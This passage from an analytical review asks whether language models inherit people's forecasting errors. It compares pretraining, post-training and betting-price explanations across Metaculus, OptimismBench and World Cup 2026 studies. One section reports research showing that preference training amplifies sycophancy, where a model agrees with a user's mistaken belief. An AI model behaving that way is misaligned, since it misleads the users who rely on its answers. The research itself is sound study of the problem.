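| Geopolitics | +0.068 (90) | −0.065 (19) | +0.074 |

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlate with people's errors at 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. Recalculating from the table gives the same figures. Spiro expected that if people were absorbing the models' biases, the correlation would rise after the launch. It was already high and then fell, so he concluded that the models had learned the biases from people.

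Five pairs of numbers can't support much of a conclusion. If the two columns were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.87, positive or negative, would still occur about one time in twenty (p = 0.053), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.99. The correlation also depends heavily on Technology. Without that topic it drops to 0.55, and four unrelated pairs would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly half the time. Removing any other topic leaves it between 0.84 and 0.96.

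The later fall in the correlation also depends on the technology questions. Without them, the correlation after the launch is +0.41 instead of −0.28. So 24 questions, 16 from before the launch and 8 from after, account for most of the match and all of the reversal. Spiro suggests that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to know a lot about technology, may have noticed the models' overconfidence and corrected for it. He also says the change may be noise, and in his own test it was not significant (p = 0.92).

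Noise is quite likely with groups this small. The community's Brier score implies a typical miss of about 0.29 on a question, so an average over 16 questions would vary by about 0.07 by chance alone, and an average over six by about 0.12. The differences between people's earlier errors on economics, geopolitics and health are no bigger than that. The data are also reported inconsistently. The counts in the table add up to 191 and 59, while the text gives 199 and 60. The method description lists "Science/Environment" where the table has "Society", which matters because there are only five topics.

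The shared outcome is a problem here too. Suppose only 20% of the technology events happened, compared with 45% of the geopolitical ones. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would both be 0.30 too high on technology and 0.05 too high on geopolitics, so their errors would match perfectly by topic. The table's single column for the models seems to pool both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from before ChatGPT's launch. The models' errors therefore share far more outcomes with people's earlier errors than with their later ones. That alone could make the match look closer before the launch than after it.

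Spiro asked the models in 2025 about questions that had resolved as early as 2019, so their training text may have included some of the answers. He argues that leaked answers would push a model towards the truth, and so would hide a bias rather than create one. That is reasonable for the models' overall lean towards "yes", but leaks could still distort the pattern across topics if the models remember some kinds of news better than others. Excluding suspicious questions only partly helps, because he flagged a question when all three models were right and more than 95% sure. That rule also removes easy questions, and it misses leaked answers that only one or two models had seen.

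It is uncertain how much such memories affect forecasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger open models remember economic outcomes and that giving them a date helps them recall those outcomes. But when the researchers used the models to estimate economic figures in real time, the memory produced no measurable gain in accuracy, though they caution that their test would have missed a modest gain.

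Finally, Metaculus forecasters aren't typical of the public. They are experienced, they track their accuracy, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any of the models'. A model that had absorbed the opinions of ordinary football fans might not resemble these forecasters at all. Spiro describes the comparison by topic as suggestive. We'd expect this result if models inherited people's errors, but it could easily have come out the same way if they hadn't.

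### Experiments that change the training text

Better evidence requires changing what a model reads and checking whether its answers change. The cleanest test is to pretrain the same model several times on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues dismissed as "costly and unrealistic" for their study of cognitive biases. Tice and colleagues did this with stories about AI, and each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Most researchers have instead continued pretraining an existing model on extra text.

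In an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra training on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text. They used one collection of news articles and one of Reddit posts for each political position. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

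The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. The largest change highlighted in the study came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 on the social scale (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Most changes were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually left the models further from the centre than earlier text did, which fits the growing polarization of American politics. But training for longer on more partisan text didn't make the models politically extreme.

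The compass test measures political opinions rather than forecasting errors, and critics have called it vague and biased. Feng and colleagues came closer to measuring errors by training the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical labelled examples to identify false political claims. The left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and missed more falsehoods from left-leaning sources, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. The extra text had mostly changed which mistakes the models made, since overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the one trained on right-wing Reddit.

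These models are now very old. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on Llama 2, a somewhat newer model that had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three collections of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English.

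The researchers asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The unscripted articles covered similar events, so frequent mentions of Chinese leaders can't explain the whole effect, and what the articles said about them also mattered.

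One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, and so did the version trained on 64,000 random web pages. The version trained on the same number of unscripted articles answered that China has a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted articles answered that it is a democratic country.

A few officials write government scripts and newspapers reprint them, so in a training corpus the scripts can look like the opinion of a crowd. Waight and colleagues found text matching scripted or state-curated news in 3.1 million documents of a widely used Chinese web collection, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites. The researchers suspect that such text is most influential when there is a lot of it, its phrasing is consistent, and the model has little other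 text in that language. English football fans also produce a lot of text, but their phrasing varies and models have plenty of other English text to learn from. The experiment shows that a slant in pretraining text can survive post-training, and the researchers replicated it with the newer Llama 3.1. They don't claim to know how closely it resembles how companies train commercial models.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the added stories made up only about 1% of the text. Those about well-behaved AI improved the models' choices even in scenarios that no story covered, where the share of bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. Stories about badly behaved AI made no difference in those scenarios. The effect of fans' optimism about England could also spread, making a model too generous to famous teams in general, or it could be limited to England.

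How common an error is also affects whether models adopt it. In Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments, even models with 3 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule that was equally common. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, smaller models favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, they favoured the false answer in 90%. If public opinion worked the same way, models would usually favour a misconception held by a clear majority of writers.

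But web pages contain clues that arithmetic problems lack. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each event as true or false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random. A model can therefore predict a page better by tracking whether the page has been reliable so far, and training will reinforce this. By the same logic, a model might learn to treat a fan forum and a page of betting odds differently, and a request for a careful probability might bring out what it learned from the odds.

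However, pretraining doesn't seem to teach models to distinguish reliably between what is true and what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains claims that are obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to judge surprising truths (a day on Mercury is longer than its year) and common misconceptions. A model that has only learned what sounds true will do badly. As pretraining went on, models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they are true and by whether they sound true, with no steady improvement.

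### Models that have read only old text

Another way to change the training text is to cut it off at a date. A model trained on nothing written after 1913 has no information about how the First World War ended, so any predictions it makes about the following decades must come from what people had written by then. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion pieces of English text.

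Researchers tested TypewriterLM's cutoff with descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how improbable each description was according to the model. This measure, called surprise, is counted in *bits*. Text given a probability of one in two scores one bit, and text given one in eight scores three. TypewriterLM's surprise rose for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. Some of the rise may reflect new vocabulary, since a model with a 1913 cutoff would give a sentence about television a low probability whatever it predicted about the future.

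It is hard to keep later information out of models trained on historical text. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and post-training examples written by today's models introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues therefore built their example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages. They report that Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, could still say who was US president in 1936.

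Despite that leak, Talkie's predictions strongly reflect its period. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reports that its model, trained on older Chinese text, reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These examples broadly support the mirror view, since models trained on a period's text take on much of its outlook, including expectations that turned out to be wrong.

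It is harder to say whose outlook that is. More than 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books, so it reflects people who got published and whose books libraries chose to keep. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model of a period's texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a modern chatbot. They make a similar point, that Talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. Those people can't be surveyed now. No modern model differs from Talkie only in its training cutoff, so a difference between their answers might come from size, the kind of text or post-training.

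More recent cutoffs would avoid some of these problems, because records of public opinion and betting exist for the same years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several suitable families of models. TiMaGPT has twelve models, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted to test forecasting without leaks, but researchers could also use the models to test for inherited bias. They could ask each model about the football season after its cutoff, then compare its signed errors with fans' predictions and bookmakers' odds from the time. The models in a family share a design, so changes from one year to the next would mostly reflect the added text. However, these models are small. TiMaGPT's are the size of the smallest GPT-2, and a model that weak may know too little about football for its errors to resemble those of fans or bookmakers.

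## The view that later training sets the bias

Two companies could pretrain models on much the same web pages, post-train them differently, and end up with chatbots that err in opposite directions. In that case, knowing what the public wrote wouldn't tell us which way a model errs. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) take roughly this view in *OptimismBench*, concluding that post-training "sets the sign of the bias" in models' probability estimates and pushes different model families in opposite directions.

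### Sixteen models and sixty scenarios

The researchers wrote 60 short scenarios about study, work, business, health, public policy and everyday life. In one, a student facing a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%. For each scenario they calculated a score called *Skew*, with both probabilities in per cent:

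Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The paper calls a positive average Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), both from Anthropic, though Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability outright, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the Skew was zero.

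A model's score also changed little from one language to another. Across 17 models and six languages, the typical variation was 1.5 points between languages and 7.2 points between models. Earlier research found that writing is more cheerful in some languages than in others, but the scores didn't follow that pattern. This counts somewhat against inheritance from the text, but a model that learned one habit of giving numbers might use it in every language.

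The main evidence comes from eleven comparisons between a base model and the chat model that its developer made from it.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
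| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all Alibaba's Qwen models and raised the scores of all Meta's Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Alibaba's training put more weight on truthfulness and Meta's put more on helpfulness.

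The claim that post-training "sets the sign" of the bias fits Llama better than Qwen. All four Llama chat models had positive scores after post-training, and three of them had negative scores before it. The Qwen chat models' scores ranged from −21.4 to +9.0 after post-training. Their starting points clearly mattered, because the three with high scores before post-training still had the three highest scores after it.

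The base models' scores are also less reliable, because some of these models often failed to give a usable number. The two Llama-3.1 base models gave one only 58–63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. The two smaller Llama base models and the Gemma base model did not have this problem, and they show the largest changes.

### What Skew measures

The formula for Skew can be rearranged:

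Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the estimates for success and failure doesn't change the score. A model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure scores zero, even if startups of that kind almost always fail. Estimates of 70% for success and 45% for failure score +15, which counts as optimistic. Estimates of 45% for success and 70% for failure also count as optimistic, with the same score, even though the model rates failure as more likely.

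In the example in the article's abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, or pessimistic, although the probability it gives for success is more than four times the one for failure. In a similar but real case in the appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, and the article describes this response as pessimistic because its Skew is −8.

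Psychologists define optimism bias as overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating the chance of bad ones, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the same definition. If a model with this bias adds 10 points to every success and takes 10 points off every failure, the two changes cancel and its Skew stays the same. A model that adds 10 points to whatever outcome the question mentions, good or bad, gains 20 points of Skew. The score therefore mainly measures whether a model tends to give high or low numbers.

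Cho and Koshiyama report the figures needed to check this for six models. The table below gives the average estimates for success and failure, with the difference in the last column.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
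| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Four of the six models rated failure as more likely than success, yet the researchers call three of those four optimistic. Gemini Pro 3.1 favoured failure by more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but they call only Sonnet pessimistic. They partly recognize the problem, writing that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both estimates and not from optimism in one direction. They also describe "classical" optimism as rating success above 50% and failure below it, which none of the six models did.

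The last column better shows which outcome a model favours, but it doesn't measure bias either, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how many such students pass.

*Acquiescence* is survey researchers' term for agreeing with whatever a question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for it. Cho and Koshiyama reply that asking about both outcomes separates their measure from acquiescence, but it doesn't, because a model that favours whatever outcome the question names will give high numbers both times. Their check for flattery is more convincing. Changing the person in the scenario to "you" or "a close friend" moved the results by less than 2 points, so flattery probably doesn't explain them.

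The same formula is a problem in a smaller test, where seven models rated the importance of a scenario's opportunities and risks from 0 to 100. All seven scored between +16 and +42, and the researchers conclude that models rate opportunities as more significant than risks. But a model that considers both important, and rates each at 70, would score +40 without favouring either.

### One sentence of context, and a warning

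In another experiment, the researchers added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario. For example, a startup's founder might have ten years of experience in the industry, or no experience of running a startup. A favourable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

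Cho and Koshiyama call this "narrative susceptibility", but an experienced founder may really be more likely to succeed. A shift of 20 points is an error only if the sentence justifies a smaller one, and the experiment doesn't measure how large a shift the sentence justifies. The experiment does show that small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of model, so researchers who compare models need to keep the wording identical.

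The researchers also tried to remove the bias by warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and telling it to correct for this. The model's mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (the figures are rounded). The researchers compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

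That comparison doesn't work, because a mean estimate and a Skew are different quantities. If the estimates for success and failure both fell by 3.6 points, the Skew would fall by 7.2, or almost three-quarters of the total. If GPT-5.4 had followed the warning exactly, lowering its estimates for success and raising those for failure by the same amount, the Skew wouldn't have changed. It's also unclear which answers went into the mean, since an average of 49.5 over both questions would imply a Skew of −1, not +10. We can conclude only that the warning lowered GPT-5.4's numbers a little.

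A warning may work better if it includes a number. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models to judge hypotheses, half of which were true. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration somewhat, and further training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities improved it much more.

### Do models lean towards "Yes"?

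If models give high numbers to whatever a question mentions, they should also overestimate the chance of "Yes" on forecasting questions. Spiro found positive signed errors on Metaculus, which fits this prediction.

However, a positive average signed error can have causes other than a bias toward "Yes". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40% of which resolved as "Yes". A forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have an average signed error of +0.10 on these questions. Most of the models did have little useful information, since only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast of 40%, and only slightly (a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24). Overconfidence can also raise the average if it is concentrated in high forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against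 Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were especially overconfident about events they rated as likely.

On other questions, many models lean towards "No". Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific results would appear by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "Yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three favoured "No". One of those three was GPT-4o, which had leaned towards "Yes" in Spiro's study, so the same model can lean either way depending on the questions. Subtracting 12 points from all of GPT-4o's forecasts because they were too high on Metaculus would have made its errors worse on questions like these.

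GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 also have clearly positive Skew, as we'd expect if Skew partly measures a tendency to affirm whatever the question mentions. But two models are too few to establish a connection.

Research on survey-style questions is just as mixed. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models and found that they generally didn't share people's response biases. But the questions used phrases like "don't you agree", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* objects that a "yes" to such a question can mean either agreement or disagreement. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the acquiescence study used almost 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "No" in English, whereas people lean towards "Yes". The benchmark's own tests found some models strongly biased towards "Yes"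 and others strongly towards "No". A human habit of agreeing that models all absorbed from the web wouldn't easily explain that variety.

### How preference training changes confidence and agreement

Evidence about calibration also supports the idea that post-training matters. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* how this could make the model's answers well calibrated too. If the answers a base model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Pretraining should already have made this adjustment if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered questions without reasoning first.

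Much post-training uses people's preferences instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Nothing in this process requires that claims the chatbot gives a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two stages of post-training by comparing three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained only on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through preference training was much worse calibrated.

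Reward models may favour confidence regardless of an answer's quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and gave them to reward models. When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models preferred the more confident one, even if the answer was bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence only on good answers. A Llama model trained with it had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower on school mathematics problems than one trained in the ordinary way, and was slightly more accurate. Since changing the reward changed the overconfidence, the reward was at least part of the cause.

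Some of this preference may come from the raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people marked down answers that expressed doubt but didn't especially favour answers that expressed certainty. The reward model it studied gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

Preference training can also make models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, a fault called *sycophancy*. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how this happens. In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a base model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers get twice the weight of correcting ones, the trained model agrees 33% of the time (0.4 out of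 1.2). With the same weights, a base model that agreed 1% of the time would go up to about 2%.

In this model of training, the reward determines the direction of the change, and the base model's existing behaviour limits how large the change can be. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias to the people who compared the answers, so a bias that appears only in post-training could still come from a crowd.

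*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) sums up the common view that post-training makes calibration worse, partly because developers rarely measure it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions on sorting users' requests into categories. Calibration got worse in five pairs but improved in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17 percentage points to 7.

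Overconfidence is also different from giving high numbers to everything. An overconfident forecaster might turn 70% into 85% and 30% into 15%, which leaves the sum at 100 and the Skew at zero. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is a closer comparison. The researchers showed models the four options on a multiple-choice question one at a time and asked how likely each was to be right. Only one option was correct, so the percentages should have averaged about 25%.

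The calibration error of the stated percentages rose after post-training in all six pairs of models, from 0.17 to 0.41 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.45 to 0.65 for Qwen3-4B. An error of 0.65 is possible only if a model gives high percentages to many wrong options. For Llama, the increase matches the rise in Skew. For Qwen3-4B, it seems to contradict OptimismBench, where post-training lowered the combined estimates for success and failure from about 100 to 85.

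How researchers present the answer may explain the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own than when the user supplies it. The gap averaged 18 percentage points across the six models and was 20 points for Qwen3-4B. In OptimismBench, the outcome always came from the user's question. Post-training may have taught Qwen models to state more confidence in their own answers without making them give high percentages in general, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

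### What comparing base and chat models establishes

Each comparison in OptimismBench is between the base and chat versions of the same pretrained model, so the pretraining text can't explain the difference between them. Post-training moved the sum of the two estimates by up to 53.5 points. Some of that shift may come from chat models being better at following a long set of instructions, but they learned to do that in post-training. A researcher who finds a lean in a chatbot therefore can't assume that it came from the pretraining text.

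The design doesn't show that the corpus is unimportant, because the corpus never varied within a pair. It also can't isolate the part of post-training that was responsible. Cho and Koshiyama calculate that five Qwen models would all move in the same direction by chance one time in 32, and four Llama models one time in 16. The agreement within each family is weaker evidence than these odds suggest, because models in the same family share much of their training and aren't independent tests. The sample is effectively two families with several pairs each, plus one pair each from Gemma and Mistral.

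Separating the effects of pretraining and later training takes a swap like the one by Itzhak and colleagues, who exchanged the post-training data of two models, OLMo and T5. With their original post-training, the models had opposite biases on two tests. One measured whether they gave too much weight to outcomes that were certain, and the other whether they judged an argument by how believable its conclusion was. After the swap, most of the OLMo versions kept their negative scores and most of the T5 versions kept their positive ones, so on these tests the pretrained model influenced the sign of the bias more than the post-training data did.

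Both studies may be right, since they examined different kinds of post-training. Itzhak and colleagues used only example instructions and answers, while the developers of the Qwen and Llama chat models also used preference training. In the Mistral comparison, preference training caused most of the loss of calibration. The studies also examined different biases, and how readily a model gives an answer like "70%" may be easier to change than how it judges an argument. Repeating the swap with preference data would help settle this.

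Even a successful swap wouldn't show whether post-training causes crowd biases. Cho and Koshiyama didn't ask people about their 60 scenarios, so we don't know whether the public's estimates also add up to more than 100%. A general tendency to give high numbers also wouldn't favour famous names. If post-training added 10 percentage points to every team's chance of winning, a model would overrate Norway as much as England. Researchers could test whether post-training creates or removes popularity bias by having the base and chat versions of the same model forecast matches between famous and little-known clubs, then checking whether the gap in signed error between the two groups of clubs differs between the versions.

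## The view that models recover the informed price

Text on the web includes betting odds and expert forecasts as well as fans' opinions, and a model trained on it could learn which sources predict results best. With a search tool, it can also look up the odds on the day. According to this view, a capable model's forecasts should be close to the informed price, without the errors of ordinary fans. The 2026 World Cup was a good test because every match had a price and the results could not have been in any of the models' training data.

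### Four models and the betting market

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four AI assistants with web access on all 104 matches. About 24 hours before each kickoff, the assistants gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could place a virtual bet of up to $100.

| Forecaster | Correct top picks | Brier score |
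|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 68.3% | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 |

All four models had the same top pick in 92% of matches. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and none had a better Brier score than the market.

The models probably stayed close to the price partly by copying the odds, which appeared in all of Claude's forecasts and 92% of ChatGPT's. The odds appeared in only 12% of Gemini's forecasts. Gemini's forecasts were still close to the price, though less close than the other models'. Gemini may have relied on information about the teams, or it may have used the odds without mentioning them.

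The models were also underconfident, as their top picks won more often than they predicted. If the models had learned to overrate favourites, we'd expect those picks to win less often than predicted. But the odds were underconfident too. Favourites with an implied probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78% of the time. Much of the gap could be luck, because in a group of 35 matches, for example, the share that favourites win would typically vary by about 8 percentage points by chance. The result counts against a large general bias towards favourites, but a model could still overrate Brazil while underrating strong teams with fewer fans.

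The virtual bets hint at the direction in which the models disagreed with the price. Claude bet against the market's most likely result in 58% of its bets, mostly choosing draws and underdogs, and lost 18% of the money it staked. The public usually prefers favourites, so Claude would not have picked up this habit from ordinary bettors. The public's preference would have been profitable here, since betting $100 on the favourite in every match made $1,041.

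### Why picks aren't enough

Other World Cup studies recorded which result a model picked, which is a poor way to tell whether it follows fans or the odds. Fans and bookmakers usually agree on which team is more likely to win, even if fans put its chance at 80% and the bookmaker puts it at 60%. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI systems with two betting markets and a group of football fans. The fans' most common pick was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the bookmaker BetVictor and 65.4% for the prediction market Polymarket. The AI systems ranged from 58.6% to 70.7%. The baselines didn't all cover the same matches or use forecasts from the same time, so the small differences mean little.

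*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with a nearly identical name, tested six models with web search. The models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches and were right 63.9% of the time, while always picking the favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time. Every prompt included the bookmaker's handicap, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the models learned in training.

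They also report that the models predicted only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred, and call this conservatism. But a draw is rarely the single most likely result, even if it has a 25% chance in every match, so a forecaster with perfect probabilities would also pick far fewer draws than occur.

### Matches that every model got wrong

Ding and colleagues list eight matches that all four models got wrong, including Norway's win over Brazil and Spain's over France. The models had backed the favourite in all eight. Any forecaster who nearly always picks the favourite will make nearly all of their mistakes this way, so the pattern does not by itself show a shared bias.

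To find a bias, we need to compare the number of failures with the number the forecasts implied. One model gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, which implies a 45% chance that Brazil would not win. Germany had a consensus probability of 75%, and a favourite at that level should fail one time in four. It was among four favourites on the list that drew after 90 minutes and then lost on penalties. Over the whole tournament, the models' top picks failed less often than their probabilities implied.

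The figure of eight seems to cover only the knockout rounds. The models agreed on about 96 of the 104 matches, and Ding and colleagues report that these unanimous picks were right about twice as often as they were wrong. That implies about 32 shared misses across the whole tournament. Even 32 would not show a bias, for the same reason.

After each match, Ding and colleagues told the models the score and asked what they had missed. When the models had picked the wrong result, their most common explanation was that they had underestimated the underdog's defence and given too much weight to the quality of the favourite's squad. The researchers suggest that future systems should give less weight to the favourite's squad quality. But these explanations were made in hindsight, and the models were already underconfident in their top picks, so lowering all of those probabilities would have made them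 more underconfident.

### Forecasts made without the web

Forecasts made with web access can't show whether a model learned something close to the price in training or looked it up. *LLM-SoccerArena* provides a better test because its seven models forecast every match both closed-book and open-book. The researchers also varied the timing (before each stage of the tournament, 24 hours before kickoff and 2 hours before) and whether the model chose a score or probabilities first, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The prompts gave the teams, stage, date and venue but no odds, rankings or recent results.

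| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One third for each result | 0.667 |
| Seven models, closed-book, 24 hours before | 0.535 |
| Seven models, open-book, 24 hours before | 0.512 |
| Seven models, open-book, 2 hours before | 0.511 |
| Closing odds | 0.498 |

The closing odds were more accurate than a forecast of one third for each result, and the closed-book forecasts achieved almost four-fifths of that improvement. Web access reduced the Brier score by another 0.023, with an uncertainty range of 0.004 to 0.040. So the models had learned most of the useful information about the teams before the tournament began. The fixtures also helped somewhat, since a prompt about a semi-final reveals that both teams have reached it.

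The best open-book model, Gemini, scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, almost the same as the closing odds. These scores aren't comparable with Ding and colleagues' figures. Their odds scored 0.469 on the same 104 matches, and the gap between the two sets of odds is much bigger than the gap between their best and worst models. They mostly used one bookmaker's opening odds, while LLM-SoccerArena combined the closing odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers.

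The seven models' forecasts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs of models. Ding and colleagues suggest that models share errors because they search the same web. But LLM-SoccerArena found that the models were about as similar without search. The average distance between their probabilities, where zero means identical, was 0.0045 without search and 0.0043 with it. The agreement must therefore come at least partly from what the models learned in training.

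That could have been the odds, but it could also have been match results, expert ratings or the opinions of fans, who clearly know a lot about which teams are strong. LLM-SoccerArena compares only its open-book forecasts with the closing odds, so it doesn't show how closely the closed-book forecasts followed the price. The models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated. For example, they gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn. But the researchers checked calibration separately for home wins, draws and away wins, and not for famous and obscure teams, so an error in favour of famous teams could have gone unnoticed.

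### Who would win the tournament?

The models recovered the price less well when researchers asked them to name the champion. Spain was Betsson's favourite, but the models picked it in only 13 of the 57 forecasts in four studies.

| Study | Forecasts | Chose Spain | Other reported choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SoccerArena | 28 | 5 | France 18 |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | 4 | |
| Shianifar and Faiud | 10 | 1 | Brazil 4, France 3, Argentina 2 |
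| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | 3 | |

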